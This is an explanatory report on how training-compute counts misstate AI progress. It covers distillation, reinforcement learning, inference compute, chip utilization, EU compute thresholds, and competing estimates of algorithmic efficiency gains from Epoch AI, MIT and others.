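A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, or greater capability with the same FLOP, so a count of training compute understates progress. The size of the effect is disputed. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year.

Better data can also improve a model without changing its compute count, because the formula for training compute includes the number of tokens but not their quality. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on one pass through 10 trillion tokens of web text, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A rival throws away the worse half of the text and trains the same size of model on the better half twice. The rival's count is also 6 × 10^24 FLOP, although its model may well be better.

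Generating synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training, takes compute that some counts leave out. Writing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to write a trillion tokens. If the first developer trained on that text as part of its 10 trillion tokens, the EU's guidelines would put the total at 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Denain and Wu's analysis for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), treats synthetic data as a research expense outside the final run, which would leave the total at 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

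### Distillation and the teacher's compute

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. The student benefits from the teacher's training, but its compute count doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model with 235 billion parameters answer 1.3 million prompts, then trained student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the answers. The largest student, trained on answers with the reasoning written out, scored about 90% on general multiple-choice tests and 91% on mathematical ones, while the teacher scored 95% on both. On mathematics questions without answer options, the student scored 75% and the teacher 92%. The teacher has 17 times as many parameters as this student but uses only about 22 billion of them on any one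 token, so the difference in computation is smaller.

There is no obviously correct way to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher, 2 × 10^23 to have it generate 100 billion tokens for a student, and 5 × 10^24 to train the student.

| What the count includes | Student's training compute |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 5.0 × 10^24 |
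| Also the cost of writing the teacher's answers | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| Also the teacher's training | 5.5 × 10^25 |

Counting only the compute used to train a distilled model, the student, makes it look remarkably efficient. A total that also includes the compute used to train its teacher avoids this, but if the developer trains five students from the same teacher, the teacher's training is counted five times. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) leaves open whether to include the larger model's compute. When the teacher belongs to a competitor, the student's developer may not know how much compute its training used. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation.

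Distillation can't entirely replace compute. In Boizard and colleagues' experiment, answers with written-out reasoning were 5 to 20 times longer than plain ones, so each took more compute to train on. For the same number of FLOP, a larger student trained on plain answers usually did as well as or better than a smaller one trained on the longer answers. Both students learned from the teacher, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the teacher contributed. An analyst at Epoch AI doubts that companies can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute by copying the leaders' ideas.

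### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Researchers then found ways of using reinforcement learning that, by Epoch AI's estimate, made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If pre-training takes 100 units and post-training takes 1, tripling pre-training raises the total from 101 to 301, while tripling post-training raises it only to 103, even though the model may improve just as much.

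Total training compute hides less of the growth in post-training as post-training becomes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI cites one estimate that companies were able to increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1 unit and pre-training stays at 100, two such increases bring post-training to 10 units and then 100, while the total rises from 101 to 110 and then 200. The first increase adds 9% to the total and the second adds 82%. Anyone watching only the total would see growth speed up suddenly, although post-training grew at a constant rate.

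Outsiders also have little idea how much reinforcement learning a company does. When Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's 2024 costs, it assumed that turning GPT-4o and its smaller version into the first reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much training compute as the base model.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 mainly because these techniques had become available. In its hypothetical example, OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training would give the same performance after only $20 million of pre-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million, about a ninth of the original. Epoch AI calls this a rough estimate because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

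That explains how a smaller run could produce a better model, but OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, or done far more post-training on a smaller model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and compute for experiments. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of testing and good training tasks, and each test takes longer on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

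The total compute used to develop GPT-5 probably rose even though the final training run shrank. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development went from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more training compute, but the size of the difference is unclear, because estimates for GPT-4.5 alone vary a great deal. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure that appears to come from benchmark scores. Its cost calculation instead assumes 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, so at 30% utilization the low end is

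40,000 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The high end is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and even the low end is above the figure in the list. Inferring compute from scores may be part of the reason, since a model that used its compute poorly will look like a smaller model. The method overestimates compute for efficient models. When Epoch AI tested it on DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24. The average error across Epoch AI's tests was a factor of 2.2.

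GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the largest known training run grew about 24-fold, from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to roughly 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI. Yet the best score on Epoch AI's capability scale began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

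### Inference compute

A model's performance depends on how much computation it uses to answer, as well as on its training compute. Suppose a model solves a programming problem 20% of the time, and an automated test can recognise a correct solution. If the model makes ten independent attempts, at least one will be correct 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10), with no change in its training compute. The count therefore understates what a developer can get from a model by running it for longer.

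*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) modelled this process mathematically and reproduced a pattern others had seen in experiments, in which accuracy rises by about the same amount each time inference compute is multiplied by a constant factor. The paper also describes earlier evidence from Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played far better when it could search through possible moves than when it relied on its neural network alone, and better still with more time to search.

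Some researchers think a lot of inference compute could replace training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating inference, suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. That hundredfold saving is better read as an illustration than as a measurement, and it would not apply to tasks where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. Epoch AI does not try to infer training compute from the scores of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their extra inference compute may change how scores relate to training compute.

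### Experiments and failed runs

Before a final training run, a company tests ideas at smaller scales, abandons some, and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated what share of the total the final runs account for, using press reports for OpenAI and stock-market filings for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
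|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose compute is uncertain, and drops to about 12% if that model's family is left out of the final runs. The shares are also of dollars, and final runs would account for a larger share of FLOP than of dollars because chips probably sit idle more often during experiments. Even so, a count of final runs almost certainly leaves out most of what these companies spent on development.

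This omission matters most when the split between experiments and final runs changes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. About half of the 2025 total went to serving users. The rest would still be far more than OpenAI had in 2023, yet its best-known model of 2025 used less training compute than the one before.

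Companies also use experiments to find better algorithms. An analyst who leaves out the compute used for experiments will treat the resulting efficiency gains as if they had required none. Jorgenson and Griliches made the same criticism of the Solow residual.

### What chips deliver

FLOP also leave out differences between chips. Two chips with the same peak speed can do very different amounts of useful work if one waits longer for data from its memory or from other chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that adds memory and communication between chips to the usual FLOP per second. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reported that, by this measure, the combined capacity of all AI chips sold so far grew 4.6× in a year for running AI agents, while their combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6×.

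The index models one kind of work, in which each request already has 262,000 tokens of context stored in memory and the chip processes about 1,000 new ones. On this workload, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips has eight times the capacity of its older H200, a much bigger advantage than it has in peak speed. But when Epoch AI checked the index against the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the findings. If the index overstates all chips by the same factor, the growth rate is still right. If it overstates newer chips more, because their software is less mature, capacity grew by less than the reported 4.6× in a year.

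Training compute also depends on the share of peak speed that chips reach. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating text. A cluster that runs for 100 days at 30% performs three times as many FLOP as it would at 10%, but costs about the same. FLOP counts therefore make reinforcement learning look cheaper than it is. An outsider who knows only the chips and the dates can also overestimate the FLOP count by assuming that reinforcement learning runs as efficiently as pre-training. In this example, the estimate would be three times too high.

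FLOP also vary in precision. By Denain and Wu's figures, an H800 can perform about 1.5 times as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones. Both kinds count equally toward total compute, so a developer who switches to 8-bit numbers can report about 50% more compute from the same chips in the same time.

### When the count overstates progress

Compute can also be wasted. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat rival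 companies' best models either, though Epoch AI's preliminary estimate of its training compute, 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, is about two and a half times GPT-4's.

Extra training compute can make a model worse. Boizard and colleagues' smallest student model scored 8% on general open-ended questions after training on mathematics answers with the reasoning written out, and 32% after training on plain answers, which took far less compute. Inference compute can be wasted too, as the students' wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times longer than their correct ones.

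Despite these cases, a count of training compute is more likely to understate progress over several years than to overstate it. Most of the cases concern single models, and companies have good reasons not to repeat an expensive mistake, whereas better algorithms spread and accumulate. For any one model, though, a very high count is weak evidence that the model leads.

### The leading models of 2026

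Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch AI's capability scale in November 2026. Neither seems to have a public figure for training compute, so nobody outside the companies can say whether the best models still use less compute than weaker ones. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5, because post-training had grown so quickly that it would soon use as much compute as pre-training. Josh You expected the first training run of 10^27 FLOP in 2027.

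Grok 4 is the largest training run on record, but Epoch AI based its estimate of the run's compute on public statements from xAI that were often vague. xAI probably did not have the most chips. Epoch AI estimates that the company, which it calls SpaceXAI since the merger with SpaceX, had the equivalent of 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025, the fewest of the five developers it made estimates for.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It finds that compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI. This spending makes larger training runs possible, but it also pays for experiments and for serving customers.

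### Compute thresholds in law

Errors in the compute count carry over to laws that rely on it, such as the EU's AI Act, which sets a 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. For example, a threshold between GPT-4.5's training compute and GPT-5's would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the stronger model.

*Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to build a highly capable model below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pre-trained model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use more inference compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. None of the laws compared in *Beyond Training* imposes an obligation based on inference compute. EU rules do count fine-tuning and synthetic data, which closes part of the gap.

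Efficiency gains also create disagreement over whether to raise or lower a compute threshold. Suppose a government set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023 to cover models as capable as the best of that year. If efficiency improved 3× a year, a developer could reach the same capability in 2026 with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the threshold. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would therefore have to lower thresholds meant to stop dangerous models, and that counting compute would become useless if a single consumer chip were enough to train one. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have asked for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. A government should lower the threshold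 over time if it wants to regulate a fixed level of danger, and raise it if it wants to regulate only the most advanced models.

The case for keeping thresholds is mostly practical. Developers have to plan their compute before they start training, so they and regulators can know in advance which rules will apply. Benchmark scores are available only once there is a model to test. Compute also needs physical chips, which come from a small number of suppliers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, install cameras and check logs of what the chips were doing, to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. They admit that this would be hard, because a determined government could spread a run over many small data centres, and inspectors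 might need to repeat some of the work on computers that both sides trust.

The critics' objections are strongest against a threshold used alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The EU's threshold creates only a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below it if its capabilities or impact are comparable. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Act also requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, supports revising the threshold and adding a way for companies to contest the presumption. With these corrections, a compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, though it cannot show that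 the models below it are safe.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to change it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The threshold appears not to have changed since. The amendments the EU adopted in 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the law firm Steptoe.

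The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures. In October it was still reviewing the answers and had not named the companies, according to *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab 48, 2026).

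## How hidden efficiency gains are estimated

A FLOP count doesn't show efficiency gains, so researchers have to infer them by comparing models. The most direct way is to reproduce an old result with newer methods and measure how much compute it takes. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition by retraining well-known open models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, until each matched AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. Ho and colleagues (2024) report that the compute needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which is about 1.7× a year.

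Doing the same for large language models is expensive, and the leading laboratories don't publish their methods. Most estimates therefore come from records of existing models. Some researchers fit an equation that relates a model's performance to its size, its data and its release date. Others find the least compute any model has used to reach a given score, and measure how fast that minimum falls.

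### Fitting a scaling law with a time trend

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of data it trained on. Ho and colleagues started from one published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

L is the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below, and the other two terms are the extra loss that comes from a limited model and a limited dataset. To allow for better methods, they assumed that progress acts like extra parameters and extra data, each growing at a steady rate:

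effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years).

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The efficiency gain is therefore the growth factor of effective parameters times that of effective data. If effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12, then in 24 months parameters double once and data twice, so effective compute doubles three times, or once every 8 months.

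"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" draws on more than 400 language models that researchers had tested on passages from Wikipedia or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. About 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023, came with all the details the equation needs. The paper compares around 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicts models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a factor of 2.7 per year (1.8 to 6.3). The ten best versions together gave a similar central figure of 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

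Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×. Compute grew roughly a million-fold over those years, so effective compute grew 22 billion-fold, with a little under two thirds of that (on a log scale) coming from compute. The often-quoted 22,000× figure is an extrapolation, since no comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000×. Ho and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model on enormous amounts of compute. Later papers often attach the figure to the years 2012 to 2023, but if the compute needed halved every 8 months for those eleven years, the gain would be about 90,000×.

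The time trend includes the effects of everything that improved over time. Developers adopted better methods and increased their budgets at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The equation also can't distinguish better algorithms from better training data, and Ho and colleagues say their figure includes both.

### Tracing the least compute for a fixed capability

The second method estimates efficiency gains without a scaling law. The analyst picks a score, lists the models that reached it, and keeps each one that used less compute than any earlier model on the list. A line through those models, with compute on a log scale, shows how fast the compute needed to reach that score is falling.

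Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The institute is a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks, then estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given score fell, using score thresholds five points apart. The median across thresholds was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds Scher trusted more was about 60×.

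Estimated efficiency gains for individual thresholds ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. The highest figure comes from a series that begins with Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. The difference arose because xAI had used a lot of compute, not because algorithms had improved that much in a week. Without Grok 3, the estimate for that threshold is still more than 3,000× a year, which is hard to believe for other reasons.

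Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, took the wide spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. Shah also argued that it would overestimate the gains, because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks or to have seen the questions, and because reasoning models get part of their score from inference compute, which the training count omits. Still, Scher and Shah made fairly similar forecasts for the year to September 2026. Scher expected the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model to fall 20-fold, and Shah expected it to fall about 13-fold. Shah agreed that 3× a year was too low for this kind of progress.

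Scher uses the term "catch-up progress" for how quickly other developers can reach a level that somebody has already reached. Unlike the leader, they can distill the leader's model and copy published methods, and they know the goal is possible. A catch-up rate can therefore help a regulator estimate how soon a smaller laboratory could reproduce a dangerous model, but it doesn't measure how much further the best laboratory would get next year with the same compute.

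### Five answers from one set of records

In the 2025 paper that introduced the capability scale, Ho and colleagues tried both methods on the same data. Their main approach uses the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, so the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

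The result depends heavily on k, which measures how much compute helps. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the four sizes within each family with the same methods and data. Llama 2 alone would give a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 alone would give a k of 0.12 and a gain of 20× a year. A lower k gives a larger gain because better methods must then explain more of the improvement.

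| Approach | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the Llama families, most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| k from the Llama families, models with the best methods for their size | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| k from all models at once, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| Regression on compute and release date together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Least compute at a fixed capability | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× |

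Fitting k to all models at once gives the lowest figure because larger models also tend to be newer, so the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. Tracing the least compute needed to reach a given level of performance gives the widest range, and it can be very misleading over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Naively extrapolating that to a year would give an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

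### From 1.1× to 300× a year

Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI in 2026. Including their error ranges, the estimates run from 1.1× to 300× a year. Each model in such a dataset needs a compute estimate, a capability score and a release date, but laboratories often keep compute secret, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to support a long trend. The 2024 equation also treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date. Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could have made the estimated rate up to nine times too high.

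Anson Ho's best guess is a gain of about 10× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×, though he says his guess "might change depending on the day". A gain of several times a year still seems likely, because different methods and individual comparisons keep producing that result. For example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Comparing OpenAI's models on that test implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

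None of the estimates handles post-training well, because companies publish little about how much compute it takes. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3× a year without explaining it. Anson Ho and a colleague estimated that the first reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from 10× more pre-training compute, but that is a single jump rather than a yearly rate.

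Estimates based on perplexity miss gains from post-training entirely. thezvi reads OpenAI's perplexity graph as evidence that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and that pre-training only began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Estimates based on benchmark scores do include gains from post-training, but most of the compute figures they use cover only pre-training. They can therefore make a model trained with a lot of post-training compute look more efficient than it was.

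Even the central estimates are hard to reconcile with what developers changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. DeepSeek's engineers changed several components, but the two networks look broadly alike.

### Testing the innovations one at a time

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran experiments to find the missing gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with the LSTM, the leading kind of language model until about 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The Transformer, which replaced it, compares each token directly with the earlier ones and underlies nearly all current language models.

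The researchers first ran ablations on a small Transformer, replacing one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, the way the network represents word order, normalization (which keeps its internal numbers in a stable range), the optimizer (which adjusts the weights), and the optimizer's schedule. Most of these components reduced the compute needed by less than 2×, and some by almost nothing.

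Multiplying the individual savings, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, predicts a total of 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. Components of the same generation tend to work well together, so undoing one change can cause more than its share of the efficiency loss from undoing them all. Adding up published improvements from separate papers is therefore likely to overstate the total.

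Gundlach and colleagues then included figures from other papers for innovations they couldn't test: 2× for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters on each token, 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into tokens. The combined gain was 76×, about 1/290 of 22,000×.

### Gains that grow with scale

All of those measurements come from very small models. If a new method helps more as models get larger, a small experiment will miss most of its value. Sanderson and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that the switch to Transformers might work this way, and Gundlach and colleagues tested it. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and fitted

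loss − 1.9 = A × compute^(−α),

where 1.9 is the floor. They found an α of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. The difference looks small, but it has a large effect. To halve the loss above the floor, an LSTM needs 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000 times as much compute, while a Transformer needs 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700 times as much. Each halving therefore increases the Transformer's advantage about 18-fold. A Transformer with the later improvements removed had an α of 0.089, close to that of the modern version, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

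The other change whose value grows with scale is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following their advice would use about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed with their Chinchilla model that parameters and data should grow in about equal proportion. Following the 2020 advice wasted little compute in small models but more in large ones.

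Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent gains account for 88% of the total, which equals 2.1× a year since 2012. The 22,000× figure that the paper compares it with is 6.5 times larger, and the gap is wider if both figures cover the same eleven years. The paper suggests that better data, better tokenizers and innovations it did not test might explain the gap.

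Anson Ho finds the idea persuasive but objects to how far the curves are extrapolated. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend them by about five orders of magnitude, and the Transformer's advantage might stop growing within that range. The total is also very sensitive to α. Changing the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's α by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, even with both curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, where there are measurements. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930×. Across this range, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain.

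Researchers also have far less practice tuning LSTMs at large scale, so better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, people thought an older optimizer was unsuitable for Transformers until others found settings that made it nearly as good. Studies of other systems disagree about whether the type of network changes α. Droppo and Elibol found a similar advantage for Transformers in speech recognition, while earlier work on translation and other tasks found little difference. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than the figure of 352×.

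If most of the gain depends on scale, developers who use little compute have seen much slower progress. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 20× over a decade, less than the 32× hardware gain that Moore's law would give. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that at a fixed 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 8. Nearly all of that gain came from the switch to Transformers.

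Many models of how AI could speed up AI research assume that more research effort brings more efficiency, whatever happens to training compute. If the gains come from running a few old ideas at larger scale, efficiency growth would slow when compute growth slows. Anson Ho now thinks a runaway acceleration from software alone is less likely than before. However, the higher overall rate of efficiency growth, 10× a year, points the other way, and gains from better data might not need larger training runs.

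### Why the rate depends on the reference algorithm

An efficiency gain compares two methods. The choice of the older method affects the size of the gain, but it affects the growth rate only when the gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a developer who trains the same type of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, changing only the amount of compute, which increases each time. The efficiency gain grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at 2× when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The table assumes a gain of 1,000× over the LSTM in the first year.

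| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000× | 2× |
| 2 | 1,630× | 2× |
| 3 | 2,660× | 2× |

Both columns are correct. Someone using 2016 methods would need more and more extra compute to keep up, but no developer is in that position. If training compute grows 4.1× a year, effective compute grows 6.7× a year measured against the LSTM and 4.1× measured against the Transformer, even with no new discoveries. A figure for effective compute therefore means little without both a reference method and a scale.

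In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes concludes that the 8-month halving time estimated by Ho and colleagues is mostly an artefact of this kind. Suppose Transformers were N times better than LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times better at the scale of 2025. If developers had adopted Transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger, the estimate would still show an extra 10× of algorithmic progress, or about 40% a year. One reader replied that the equation should avoid this mistake because the data contain Transformers from several years and of many sizes. If the later ones were no better for the same compute, the fit would show no progress. That is right in principle, but in practice newer models were nearly always larger as well. When Ho and colleagues tried to check their result with non-Transformers alone, they had about half the data left, and the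 95% interval was too wide to rule out zero progress.

### Double counting and the price of a new GPT-2

Byrnes has a different objection to a figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that better methods were cutting the cost of a given capability by about 4× a year. Over seven years, that rate would amount to a 16,000-fold improvement in methods, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. Several readers pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, but Byrnes thinks even a more modest reading implies an improvement of at least 3,000×.

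Byrnes suspects that part of the 4× is engineering work that compute counts already include. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips at 60% of their peak speed. It buys another 10,000, and utilization falls to 40% because chips spend more time waiting for one another. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60%, which they may reasonably call a 1.5× improvement. The company now has twice as many chips running at the same 60% as before, so its compute has exactly doubled. An analyst who multiplies the doubling of chips by the engineers' 1.5× will get 3× instead.

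Published figures suggest that this sort of work mostly keeps utilization from falling. One reader listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that reached between 30% and 55% of peak speed, with no sustained rise. Byrnes, who acknowledges having no experience training language models, is guessing about what Amodei included. Anyone who multiplies a company's own estimate of its improvements by the growth of its chips risks making this error. The error doesn't affect the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which is calculated from parameters and tokens and doesn't use chip speed.

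As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. By Karpathy's estimate, OpenAI paid about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. The cost has thus fallen about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months, which looks like a striking confirmation of the 8-month figure. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

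| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Faster code for the same calculations | 2.5× |
| Better training data | 8× |
| Total | 600× |

Only the first factor rests on a measured trend, a 30% yearly improvement in FLOP per dollar. Byrnes chose the others to be plausible and to multiply to the right total. A fall in cost is a poor measure of the efficiency gain, because cheaper hardware and faster code save money without reducing the number of FLOP. On these figures the efficiency gain is 5 × 8, or 40×, which is 1.7× a year, the same rate Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition.

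### How much of the gain comes from data

Byrnes's largest factor is better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues from experience, without measurements, that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3's developers used a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions aimed at the skills benchmarks test. Companies have also been paying for expert-written data on a large scale, and two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

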